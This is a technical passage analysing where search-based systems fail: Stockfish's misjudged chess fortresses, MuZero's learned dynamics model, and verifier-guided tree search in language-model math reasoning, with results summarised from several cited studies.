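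Training does little to correct how Stockfish's network scores fortresses. A large material lead nearly always wins, and the network was trained on scores from moderately deep searches, which also rate fortresses as winning. Searching deeper does not help much, because the pieces only move back and forth and every leaf has the same inflated score.

The search finds the draw only when it reaches the limit set by the *fifty-move rule*, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row (100 half-moves in total) without a capture or a pawn move. The original network had no input for the number of half-moves counted so far, so it gave the same arrangement of pieces the same score whether the count was 0 or 99. Code outside the network makes a rough adjustment, which in an early 2026 version of Stockfish multiplies the score by (1 − count/199). A score of 600 falls to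 about 450 at a count of 50 and to 302 at 99. At 100 the search scores the position as a draw, which is zero.

### Scores that stop rising

Guid and Bratko suggest a test for fortresses that works with any engine. In a won position, the score should rise as the search goes deeper and gets closer to the win. In a fortress, the score should stay high but stop rising. They ran Rybka and another engine, Houdini, on twelve fortresses from an endgame manual, and in all twelve the scores levelled off.

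They did not test a matching set of won positions, though one of their own examples shows that scores can stay flat in those too. An older version of Rybka, searching four or more half-moves deep, gave every won position with king and rook against king the same score, 4.92, because its evaluator did not give higher scores for progress toward checkmate. At a depth of ten half-moves, Rybka failed to win 19 of 100 such games within the fifty-move limit, but it won every game at a depth of two, where the scores did rise.

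In another position, which looked like a fortress, White could win by sacrificing two pawns, beginning with g4. In its normal mode, Rybka did not recommend g4 at any depth up to 30. When Guid and Bratko set it to compute exact scores for all legal moves, g4 became its first choice at depth 17. Both runs used the same evaluator, so the failure in normal mode was a search error.

### The Stockfish–Leela game of April 2025

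Uski, in *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*, posted the moves of a game that Stockfish, as White, played against Leela Chess Zero on 8 April 2025. On move 47, Stockfish put a knight on f5. Leela gave up its queen for the knight, and White's pawn recaptured. In the resulting position, capital letters are White's pieces:

```
8   .  .  .  b  .  .  k  .
7   .  .  .  .  .  .  r  n
6   .  .  .  p  .  .  .  p
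5   .  .  p  P  p  P  p  P
4   .  p  P  .  .  .  .  .
3   p  P  .  .  .  .  .  .
2   P  .  .  .  .  .  Q  .
1   .  K  .  .  .  .  R  R
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White has a queen and two rooks against a rook, a bishop and a knight. By Shannon's piece values, White is seven points ahead. But black pawns block every white pawn except the one on f5, and Black's bishop blocked that one on the next move. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) says people can easily see the fortress, because White's queen and rooks have no way in. According to the column, Stockfish had rated the position before the sacrifice as practically a certain win.

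An investigator could begin with the static score, which Stockfish has a command to print. In versions with two networks, the printout also helps locate the fault because it shows both the larger network's score and the score the engine would use in play, which may come from the smaller network. The code around the network also adjusts the second score, so only a large difference between the two scores would point to the smaller network.

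Next come the scores at increasing depth. Contributors to Uski's thread analysed the position with several engines, and their scores, in pawns for White, include these:

| Engine and position | Search | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Promenade, a Stockfish variant, before White's knight move | depth 23 | 2.60 |
| Promenade, same position | depth 43 | 4.24 |
| Stockfish 17.1, with Black to choose the queen sacrifice | depth 35 | 3.12 |
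| Stockfish 17.1, same position, after also analysing a later one | depth 60 | 1.99 |
| Stockfish 17.1, 33 moves after the sacrifice | depth 52 | 1.03 |

Promenade's score rises with depth, which suggests a real win by Guid and Bratko's test. But the test works only after the search has found the defence, and none of the main lines Promenade printed included the queen sacrifice as Black's reply. Its search was therefore examining positions where no fortress existed.

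Stockfish 17.1 ranked the queen sacrifice first among Black's replies. It scored the next best reply at 5.27, so its choice for Black was right, although its score was far too high. Peter Martan, who ran the analysis, had first stepped forward through the later moves and back again, so the engine's memory already held results from those positions, which helped it.

The last row of the table shows the effect of the fifty-move rule. By then the players had made 65 half-moves without a capture or pawn move, so a search 52 half-moves deep could reach the limit. In the line Stockfish expected, White moves pieces around until the count reaches 97 and then gives up a rook for a pawn. White's pawns can't move, so only a capture like this can reset the count. The engine is postponing a draw that its search has just found, though the line looks like an attempt to win.

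A second engine provides an independent evaluation, but a disagreement shows only that at least one of the engines is wrong, not which one. An old version of Leela immediately chose the queen sacrifice and scored it at 0.85 for White, compared with 8.27 for the next reply it listed. In Martan's most careful run, Crystal, another variant of Stockfish, lowered the score to 0.11 after searching about 113 billion positions in nearly 27 minutes. Obsidian found the sacrifice quickly, but its score still favored White by about three pawns. Even a newer version of Leela did not quickly reach a score near zero.

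Playing the position out gives better evidence. Stockfish gave up a rook on move 83, with the count at 69, and then pushed its f-pawn as far as it would go. This reset the count, but the fortress still held. The organisers' software declared a draw after move 132, when the count had reached 91. The game does not prove that White had no win, and endgame tablebases can't settle the question because they cover far fewer than the 21 pieces left after the queen sacrifice. But one of the strongest engines failed to find a win in 84 moves, and The Spectator's explanation of why the queen and rooks can't get in makes one unlikely.

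The evaluator clearly misjudged the fortress, but it is less certain that this left Stockfish worse off. To work out how much White's 47th move lost, we would need to know whether White had a better move, and none of these analyses establishes that.

### The smaller network

The fault may also lie in only one part of the evaluator. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, added a smaller, faster network for positions that are easily decided. The same release removed the last of the hand-written evaluation. The early 2026 code chooses between the networks in two steps:

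1. If the difference in material exceeds 962 points, or between four and five pawns, the engine uses the smaller network.
2. If the smaller network's score is within 277 points of zero, the larger network scores the position again.

The second step is meant to catch close positions in which one side is ahead in material. It fails in a fortress because the engine uses the larger network only if the smaller one first scores the position as close. By Stockfish's piece values, White's lead in the April game was about 2,000 points, more than twice the threshold. If the version in that game used similar thresholds, the smaller network probably scored most of the fortress positions. Scoring them with the larger network alone would show whether it is any more accurate.

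### How correction history works

According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, *correction history* and other search refinements make the engine significantly better at evaluating fortresses, but the notes give no measurements. Correction history compares the network's static scores with search results and uses the differences to adjust later scores. The code already contained it in January 2025, so the engine that misjudged the April fortress probably had an earlier form of it.

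The engine keeps tables of corrections. One has an entry for each arrangement of pawns, and others depend on the knights and bishops, on each side's pieces, and on recent moves. (To save memory, some different arrangements may share an entry.) After a search of a position that meets certain conditions, such as not being in check, the 2025 code does the following:

1. It subtracts the static score from the search result, multiplies by the search depth and divides by 8. It limits the result to between −256 and 256.
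2. It multiplies this by a weight that differs between tables. For the pawn table the weight is 111/128.
3. It updates the entry e with this weighted number b by the rule that Stockfish's history code gives:

new e = e + b − e · |b| / 1024

Suppose the static score is 600 and a search eight half-moves deep returns 450. The difference is −150, and the weighted value is −130. An entry that starts at 0 becomes −130, then −244 after a second identical result and −344 after a third. The steps shrink as the entry approaches its limit of −1,024.

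To score a new position, the engine looks up the position's correction history entries, combines them and adds the result to the network's score. The pawn table can change a score by at most 60 points, and all the entries together can change it by at most 312, or about one and a half pawns. If the network scores a fortress at 1,000, correction history can lower the score only to 688.

Correction history also works only when the search result differs from the static score. If every leaf below a fortress has the same inflated score, the difference is zero and the engine has nothing to correct. The adjustment for the fifty-move count may provide the first difference, since leaves deeper in the tree have a higher count and so a lower score. Locked pawns would then help, because every position in the fortress has the same pawn arrangement and so uses the same correction entry. This would explain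 the improvement described in the release notes, but it is an inference from the code, and the developers have not tested it separately.

The corrections affect pruning as well as scores. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346* (2025) records a January 2025 change that raises the futility margin where the corrections are large. This makes the search less likely to skip moves in positions like those where the network has recently been wrong.

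### Comparing the repairs

Stockfish 19, also released in 2026, changed the network's inputs and removed the smaller network, which had underperformed in some positions. The developers had a strong Leela network rescore all the training positions, so Stockfish's network now learns from Leela's evaluations.

| Repair | Where it acts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty-move adjustment | hand-written code after the network | removes at most half the score before the draw |
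| Correction history | scores during a search | corrects by at most 312 points in the 2025 code |
| Retiring the smaller network | choice of evaluator | helps only where the larger network is better |
| Training on Leela's scores | the network's weights | copies Leela's errors too |

The first two repairs compensate for the network's mistake after it occurs, while the last two try to remove it. An investigator could measure how much each repair contributes by undoing one at a time and running Stockfish 19 on a set of known fortresses.

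### Why rare faults survive testing

Stockfish's developers judge most changes by whether they win more games. Their testing system, Fishtest, first plays short games between the changed engine and the current one. For a change meant to add strength, it uses these games to compare two hypotheses, a gain of 0 points and a gain of 2 points on a version of *Elo*, the chess rating scale. Fishtest stops when the results are about 19 times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. A change that passes must then pass again in longer games. The change to the futility margin needed 545,504 short games and 125,994 longer ones.

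A fix for misjudged fortresses is unlikely to pass such a test. Suppose the fault loses the engine half a point in one game out of 10,000. Fixing it completely would raise the average score by 0.00005 points per game, or about 0.03 Elo. Confirming a gain this small would take tens of millions of games. If the fix also slowed the engine slightly, the slowdown could easily lower the score by more than the fix raised it.

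Self-play also hides faults that both players share, as in KataGo's ratings. Games against Leela are more revealing. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) mentions a game in which Stockfish's score showed a win while Leela's was close to zero, but calls such differences "quite rare" in recent finals. Stockfish won that final and the match that included the April fortress.

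The contributors' guide defends this way of working on the grounds that repeated, deepening searches correct many mistakes, so overall behaviour matters more than handling every unusual case. Its example is *razoring*, which cuts a search short when the score looks hopeless. The code compares the score against bounds that appear to be off by one, but correcting them made the engine weaker. The guide concludes, "Sometimes bugs that pass testing should remain." This policy is reasonable for a program meant to win games, but it gives no assurance to someone using Stockfish to judge a particular position.

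The developers do not always follow the test results. In May 2026 they proposed removing the smaller network, and the tests only had to show that this did not make the engine noticeably weaker. The change failed in both short and very long games, but the developers accepted it anyway. In the 386,998 very long games, the new version won 99,181 and lost 99,760, a difference of about half an Elo point.

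Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) gives the developers' reasons for removing the smaller network. The larger network's design had advanced while the smaller one's had stayed the same, so they had two designs to maintain and two networks to train. Removing the smaller network slowed the engine by about 2.5 percent. They expected a slowdown of this size to weaken the engine more than the tests showed, which suggested that the smaller network's poor scores had been hurting its play. They also mentioned a fortress from one of the test games, which the old version seemed to misjudge because the difference in material meant that the smaller network evaluated every position.

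## Checking the learned model as well: MuZero

Stockfish and KataGo search with the exact rules of their games, so every position they score could really arise. MuZero searches without the rules, using a learned dynamics model to predict where each action leads. That model is a third possible source of failure, because it may predict the wrong consequences even when the search examines the right actions and the evaluator judges real situations well.

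### What replaces the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognize the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all of this with three learned functions:

1. The *representation function* h turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a block of numbers called a *hidden state*.
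2. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
3. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value.

The search calls h once, at the root, and then calls g and f for each new node. It rules out illegal moves only at the root, so deeper in the tree it can make illegal moves or play on after the game has ended. The network has to learn to give illegal moves low priors and to keep the value of a finished game constant.

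In training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes the first situation and applies g to the actions that followed, without seeing any later observations. After each of K imagined steps (K is 5), it compares its predictions with the record:

loss = Σ [ℓr(u, r) + ℓv(z, v) + ℓp(π, p)] + c‖θ‖², summing the bracket over steps 0 to K

The three ℓ terms measure the errors in the predicted reward r, value v and policy p, and the last term discourages large network weights. The target u is the real reward, and π is the share of visits the search gave each action when the game was played. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari video games, z is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus the value the search computed for the state after those steps. Earlier searches therefore supply the policy target and, in Atari, part of the value target.

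### Why imagined states are hard to check

This loss only requires a hidden state to support correct predictions, not to resemble the world. This aim is known as *value equivalence*. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) defines it for a chosen set of policies. The model must give each policy in the set the same value as the real environment does, from every state. If a game shows clouds that never affect the score, a model can move them at random, freeze them or leave them out and still be value equivalent.

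Grimm and colleagues proved that perfect planning in a model that is value equivalent for all deterministic policies gives an optimal policy in the real environment. The guarantee can fail if the model lacks value equivalence for just one of these policies. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may underestimate its value and the planner may choose a worse one. MuZero learns only from actions that its own past policies took, so a low training loss is weak evidence that the model is accurate for policies MuZero has never tried.

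An investigator can look at the board at any node in KataGo's search, but a node in MuZero's search holds only a hidden state, a set of numbers that could take many equally correct forms. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero agents with a *decoder*, a network that draws the observation from the hidden state. In Go, the decoder drew the stones accurately for the first few predicted steps, but they were blurred by the twentieth. A wrong picture is only weak evidence that the model is wrong, however. In Breakout, a game of hitting a ball at bricks, the decoder could not draw the ball even from the hidden state of a real screen, yet the agent averaged 359 points, close to the 383 of an agent trained without a decoder. It could hardly have scored so well without tracking the ball, so the hidden state probably contained the ball's position in a form that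 the decoder could not recover.

### The swap test

The predicted values are easier to check. Take a sequence of actions whose real outcome is known. Let v(imagined) be the network's value after imagining the sequence, v(observed) its value after encoding the real observation at the end, and V the true value. Then

v(imagined) − V = [v(imagined) − v(observed)] + [v(observed) − V]

The first bracket is the dynamics model's share of the error and the second is the evaluator's. If the three values are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the model contributes 0.4 of the error and the evaluator 0.1. This split is approximate, because the functions are trained together and f may have learned to compensate for g's usual mistakes.

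To find out how much each error costs in actual decisions, an investigator can swap the parts one at a time:

1. Run the agent as it is and record its score.
2. Replace the dynamics function with the true simulator, keeping the value network, prior, search and budget. The change in score measures what the model's errors cost.
3. Restore the learned model and replace the value network, ideally with an oracle.
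4. Replace both, because the gain from one repair can depend on the other.

In a related comparison, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero in Go with AlphaZero, which searches using the exact rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times the search time used in training. But the two systems also have different value networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learned model.

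*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) carried out the second step on seven tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With the simulator, searches of 25 to 625 visits improved on the ordinary agent by a median of only about 2 percentage points. With the learned model, a search of 625 visits scored a median of 4.7 points below the ordinary agent. The largest gain came in Ms. Pacman, where 625 visits with the simulator more than doubled the score. However, the simulator also gave the search access to information the agent could not see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

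Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the search itself with a breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even with the simulator. In Sokoban, five visits are enough to try all five actions once, but choosing the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the prior without any search. Because the simulator makes no prediction errors, they attribute the collapse to the value network, which seems to misjudge the results of actions that the agent rarely takes. Their breadth-first search also backs up the highest value instead of the average, which worsens overestimation by selection and may have contributed to the collapse.

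Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on up to 100 mazes of a simplified Ms. Pacman and tested them on new ones. Scores fell sharply beyond 125 visits when the search used the learned model, but began to fall only at 3,125 when it used the simulator. The simulator's exact rules delayed the decline but did not prevent it, so the value network or the prior must also have been at fault.

### Where the model is accurate

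He and colleagues examined the model more directly. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the actual total from the environment. This comparison doesn't use the value network.

When an agent followed its own policy for up to the number of steps imagined in training (ten for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five for Breakout), the error was close to zero over short sequences and grew steadily with length. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger. The models were therefore not value equivalent even for the policies that had produced their training data.

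He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and every sequence of four actions in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. They then tested models saved at one point in training on policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. A model that undervalues a better policy can keep the search from finding it, no matter how many visits the search makes.

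To see how this affects planning, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model, for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They ran this search with the learned model and with the true one, each with the learned prior and with equal priors for all actions. With the learned model, the results were:

| Environment | Equal priors | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|
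| Cart Pole | works partly, well below the true model | beats the prior alone, below the true model |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | beats the prior alone, below the true model |
| Breakout | fails completely | improves with visits, never beats the prior alone |

He and colleagues conclude that the prior saves time and also keeps the search among actions whose consequences the model predicts well. If it only saved time, extra visits should make up for its absence. They largely did with the true model, but the gap closed much more slowly with the learned model. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also measured the errors along the paths the search followed, and these were smaller with the learned prior than with equal priors. They made this direct check in only one environment, early in training, but the tests of unlikely sequences support the same conclusion in all three environments.

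This makes search errors harder to fix. If KataGo misses a good move because the move's prior is too low, more exploration is a sensible fix. In MuZero, more exploration also sends the search toward actions whose results the model predicts badly, so it may replace a search error with a model error.

The true model made a large difference in these experiments but little difference to most of Hamrick and colleagues' agents, probably because of the value network. In a complete agent, the model has to be right only until the search reaches a leaf, where the value network estimates the remaining return. Without that network, the model had to predict up to 128 steps ahead in Lunar Lander, although it had been trained on only ten. He and colleagues therefore measured the model's limits, and Hamrick and colleagues measured how much those limits affect a complete agent's performance.

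### Does planning correct the model's errors?

Guei and colleagues are more optimistic than He and colleagues. They studied Breakout, Ms. Pacman, Pong and two board games, Go on a 9-by-9 board and Gomoku (five in a row). They too found that errors generally grow with each imagined step. In the board games, a search of 400 visits averaged 15 steps deep, three times the number of steps imagined in training. But they argue that the search makes up for these errors by averaging. In Go, the average of 15 or 30 imagined values was much more accurate than a single one, probably because the errors partly cancelled. In Pong, the errors mostly went in the same direction, so averaging made no difference.

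They also found that impossible positions in the search tree can be harmless. In one Gomoku search, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the network still valued the position as a win for Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

Larger searches made the Go and Gomoku programs stronger and did not change the Pong program's performance. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of visits. Schrittwieser and colleagues' Atari agents declined only slightly at large search budgets. Those agents were much stronger, scoring 864 points in Breakout, so weaker networks may explain part of the decline that Guei and colleagues saw.

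Guei and colleagues conclude that planning corrects the model's errors, whereas He and colleagues conclude that these errors limit what planning can achieve. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Guei and colleagues averaged values along games that their agents had played, and He and colleagues also found the model most accurate on likely actions. A search also tries unlikely actions, which those averages do not cover. Stronger play with more visits does not prove that planning corrects the model's errors, since more search also makes up for a faulty value network when the rules are exact. Repeating the budget sweep with the true simulator and the same value network would separate the two effects, but Guei and colleagues did not do this.

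Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found that the loss causes a different problem in versions of MuZero whose model draws the next state at random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, worth 1, or state B, worth 0. In training, the model draws one of these states, and the real game independently reaches one of them. When the model draws A, the real game has reached B half the time, so the average target for A is 0.5, and the same is true for B. The loss is therefore lowest when the network assigns both states a value of 0.5, even if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

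In a swap test, replacing the model with the simulator would not help, so we would blame the value network, even though it has learned exactly what its loss trained it to learn. Voelcker and colleagues fix this by correcting the model's loss and training the value network separately on real states. The original MuZero avoids the problem because its model always predicts a single next state. Voelcker and colleagues proved that, under certain continuity conditions, such a model can predict values correctly one step ahead even in a random environment. In their robot experiments, however, random models did better on the simulated dog and a single-prediction model did best on the humanoid, so it is still unclear which works better in practice.

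### Faults that the search trains into the network

All these tests examine networks after training, but the search has also shaped those networks. Hamrick and colleagues separated its roles by training versions of MuZero on eight tasks (the earlier seven and 9-by-9 Go). They limited the search to one step when computing training targets, or switched it off when choosing actions. On their scale, an untrained agent scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100:

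| Search for training targets | Search to act in training | Search to act in tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step | no | no | 46.7 |
| full | no | no | 68.5 |
| one step | yes | no | 66.7 |
| full | yes | no | 90.3 |
| full | yes | yes | 100 |

An agent that had trained with full search kept about 90 percent of its performance when it stopped searching. The main exceptions were Go, where it kept 56 percent, and a robot task called Acrobot, where it kept 33 percent. So in most of these tasks, planning mattered more during training than when the agent chose an action.

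Search during training can make the learned networks worse as well as better. Hamrick and colleagues varied how deep the search could go during training, then tested the agents without search. Deeper training searches produced stronger agents in Go but weaker ones in the simplified Ms. Pacman. Since the tests used no search, the difference must come from what the networks had learned.

A fault can pass from the search to the network like this:

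1. Early in training, a good action has a low prior, and the search gives it no visits.
2. The visit counts become the policy target, so training lowers the prior further.
3. The agent never takes the action, so the recorded games do not show what follows it.
4. Later, an investigator forces the search to try the action, and the model wrongly predicts a bad result.

If replacing the learned model with the true simulator restores the right decision, the swap test has correctly located the error in the model, but earlier searches caused that error by leaving the action out of the training data. The planner added to the robot agent MR.Q similarly distorted a value network through the actions it chose. MuZero, like KataGo, adds noise at the root of the search to make such gaps in the training data less likely.

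Retraining on the same games would not fill the gap. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze reruns the search on old games with the newest network and uses the results as policy targets in 80 percent of training updates. This replaces outdated targets, but it adds no record of what happens after an action the agent never took. To find the origin of such a fault, an investigator needs networks and search logs saved during training, which would show whether the action's prior fell before the search ever tried it.

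## Counting failures by stage in language-model tree search

Unlike MuZero's hidden states, the partial answers in language-model tree search are plain text, and there is usually no dynamics model that could have caused the failure. An investigator can test a partial answer by having the generator finish it several times and comparing the results with the known answer. These tests can locate the step at which the search discarded the last partial answer that could still have led to the correct one.

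### One round of verifier-guided beam search

Most of the experiments use a form of beam search that works on whole reasoning steps instead of tokens and ranks them with a verifier. Its two settings are K, the number of candidates per round, and b, the number it keeps.

1. The generator writes K/b different next steps for each of the b partial answers, which gives K candidates.
2. The verifier scores every candidate.
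3. The search keeps the b candidates with the highest scores and discards the others for good.
4. When all b answers are finished, the system picks one, usually by score or by majority vote.

With b = 8 and K = 64, the search discards seven candidates out of eight in every round.

Language-model tree search can lose a right answer at three stages. The generator may produce no good next step, the search may drop every good partial answer, or the system may finish a right answer but select a wrong one. If the system selects by score, a wrong selection is clearly an evaluator error. Dropping a good partial answer is harder to classify. The verifier scored it too low, but if it would have given the finished version the highest score, the drop is also a search error, caused by the evaluator error. The same thing happens when Stockfish prunes a branch because of a bad static score.

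### Finding where the valid paths vanish

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, counted failures in the first two places. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators, after training them further on school problems from GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The verifier in this count was an *outcome-supervised value model*, which is trained on whether final answers are correct and estimates the chance that a partial answer will lead to a correct one.

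For each candidate, the generator wrote 4 completions on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. If any of them reached the right result, Yu and colleagues called the candidate valid. Here is an invented example with K = 4 and b = 2:

| Round | Valid among the four candidates | Valid among the two kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

The generator still produced a valid candidate in round 3 and the search dropped it, so this is a selection failure. If round 3 had contained no valid candidate, it would be a generation failure. (As Yu and colleagues word the two definitions, they overlap, because a search that has dropped every valid path will usually generate none later. Their shares add up to 100 percent, so they presumably counted the first round in which the valid paths vanished.)

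Selection accounted for 88.6 percent of the failures on GSM8K with DeepSeekMath and 83.5 percent with Mistral. Its share was lower on MATH, at 80.0 percent with DeepSeekMath and 77.1 percent with Mistral. Most of the failed rounds had few valid candidates.

The validity test is easy to pass, so the count tends to overstate selection failures. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally poor and each completion has a 1 percent chance of being right. Each candidate then has a 15 percent chance of passing the test, so the round will almost certainly contain some valid ones. A search that keeps eight candidates will keep no valid ones about 28 percent of the time, and the count will record a selection failure even though no candidate was better than another.

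Another result from Yu and colleagues also suggests that the measure needs careful interpretation. They replaced the strict ranking with a random draw that favored high scores to varying degrees. At the weakest setting, if scores run from 0 to 1, the top candidate is only about 11 percent more likely to be drawn than the bottom one. This nearly random choice kept at least one valid candidate more often than the verifier's top eight did, by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on difficulty levels left out of training. This can happen even if the verifier is no worse than chance. Its top eight may resemble each other and fail together, whereas a random eight are more varied, and the measure requires only one valid survivor.

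They also let the generator finish each candidate once and had the same verifier score the finished text. On MATH, selecting by that score alone improved the result by only 1.7 points. The gain should have been larger if the verifier had misjudged only unfinished answers.

### Search against repeated sampling

The alternative to search is *repeated sampling*, in which the generator writes several complete answers independently. Yu and colleagues compared the two by *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished answer. The table gives search's lead over repeated sampling in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. The last column is for models trained only on levels 1 to 4.

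| Verifier | Finished answers | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-supervised | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome-supervised | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

On the hardest problems, search with the outcome-supervised verifier was 7 points ahead with one finished answer but 24 points behind with 32. The process reward model did worse at 32 answers. Yu and colleagues suspect the cause was its training data, which were noisy and lacked some labels.

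Coverage favors repeated sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any one of 32 answers is right, even though the right answer must still be picked out. Coverage is the right measure when an exact checker can pick it out, as with formal proofs. Otherwise a verifier or a vote has to choose, and part of the 24 points may be lost at that stage. However, the comparison also favors search because it ignores how much text each method generates. Search generates eight steps for each one it keeps, so one answer from search takes roughly as much text as eight independent answers.

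Yu and colleagues also tested the first round alone, to exclude the effect of the generator's later steps, and increased the number of candidates up to 256. With more candidates, a perfect selector would have found valid ones for more and more problems, but the verifier's selections improved little, levelled off or became worse. The gap remained even when the search kept 16 candidates. Because this test directly compares the verifier with a perfect selector on the same candidates, it is stronger evidence against the verifier than the shares of failures attributed to each stage.

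### What best-of-eight leaves unsolved

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured the accuracy of the final answer the system picks. They tested one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with the process reward model made for it, on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among eight answers | 71.4% |
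| Best-of-eight, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of eight answers right | 79.8% |

The differences between best-of-eight, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search could be due to chance, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial answer anywhere in the tree, used the same generator and verifier but reached far fewer finished answers, so its poor result is mainly a failure of the search.

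In the last row, best-of-eight fails on 20.2 percent of problems because none of the eight answers was right, and on another 7.1 percent because the verifier chose a wrong answer when the generator had written a right one. By this count, about a quarter of the failures are due to the verifier, whereas Yu and colleagues attribute more than three quarters of the failures in their study to selection.

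Much of the difference probably comes from how many samples each team drew when looking for a right answer. One test gives the generator eight complete answers, while the validity test gives it up to 64 × 16 = 1,024 completions in a single round of search. Each extra sample can reveal that a problem the generator "could not solve" had a good path that the search missed. The share of failures attributed to each stage therefore means little unless the number of samples is reported too, just as the credit for a repair in chess endgames depended on which repair was made first.

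Cinquin and colleagues also found that the verifier's scores for partial answers had a correlation with the correctness of the final answer of about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They see this as a fault in how the verifier learned to credit individual steps, which fits the other results. In a search that keeps only the best candidate, raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 changed accuracy from 71.6 to 71.2 percent. Their Monte Carlo search, which uses only the scores of finished answers, had the best average rank among the tree searches.

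Some of the fall would occur even with a perfect verifier, because early steps don't settle the outcome. If half of the partial answers have a 60 percent chance of ending right and the other half 80 percent, a verifier that outputs these exact chances has a correlation of only 0.22 with the results. The correlation near the end is stronger evidence against the verifier, because a finished answer is either right or wrong. A perfect verifier would reach 1 there, and this one reached 0.5.

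### How accurate the verifier has to be

If the verifier is the weak part, improving it should show when tree search starts to pay. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested this with a simulated verifier of adjustable accuracy. The generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K problems. For each candidate program, the simulation worked like this:

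1. It computed a true score s between 0 and 1 by comparing the program's output with the correct output.
2. It returned s with probability τ and the inverted score, 1 − s, otherwise.

At τ = 1 the simulated verifier is an oracle. Chen and colleagues then compared tree search with *re-ranking*, another name for best-of-n, using five samples. Tree search did consistently worse when τ was 0.8 or lower, but at 0.9 its performance rose sharply and it overtook re-ranking. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise lists 90 percent accuracy as a requirement for Monte Carlo tree search.

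The threshold is so high because a tree search calls the verifier repeatedly. If the verifier wrongly rejects a good branch with probability α each time, a good path survives m checks with probability (1 − α)^m. For a good path to survive ten checks at least half the time, α can be at most 6.7 percent, and for a hundred checks the limit is 0.7 percent. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) derives the same pattern for logic and graph-coloring puzzles, where the tolerable rate shrinks in proportion to 1/m. A problem with many good paths tolerates a higher rate, since the search needs only one of them.

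Real verifiers behaved somewhat differently from the simulated one. When GPT-3.5 could see the output of each query, it ranked the correct query above the wrong one in 90.0 percent of Spider pairs. Yet with GPT-3.5 as the verifier, tree search solved 66.0 percent of the problems and re-ranking solved 67.0 percent. The simulation inverts scores at random, while a real verifier's mistakes tend to fall on particular kinds of program, and a search can run into the same mistake repeatedly. The 90 percent threshold therefore applies to random errors and may be too low for real ones.

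With the oracle, tree search reached 76.2 percent on Spider, compared with 71.0 for re-ranking, but on Bird the figures were 29.3 and 27.0, a difference that could be chance. Tree search with the oracle failed on 25 Bird problems that another method, which repeatedly revises a complete program, solved with the same oracle. In 12 of these, tied scores led the search to the wrong partial program. Scores can tie because every step may score zero until the search finds a correct program. The evaluator made no error in those 12 cases, but its scores did not help the search choose between partial programs.

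Chen and colleagues also examined problems that re-ranking solved and tree search did not, using their best real verifiers. The verifier had scored a wrong program above a correct one in 17 of 28 such cases on Spider, 12 of 24 on Bird and 6 of 9 on GSM8K. In the remaining third to half of cases, the search explored too little and ended before finding a correct program, so a better verifier alone would not have fixed them. The cases were chosen because tree search lost to re-ranking, so they do not represent all its failures.

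### Where tree search with a learned verifier won

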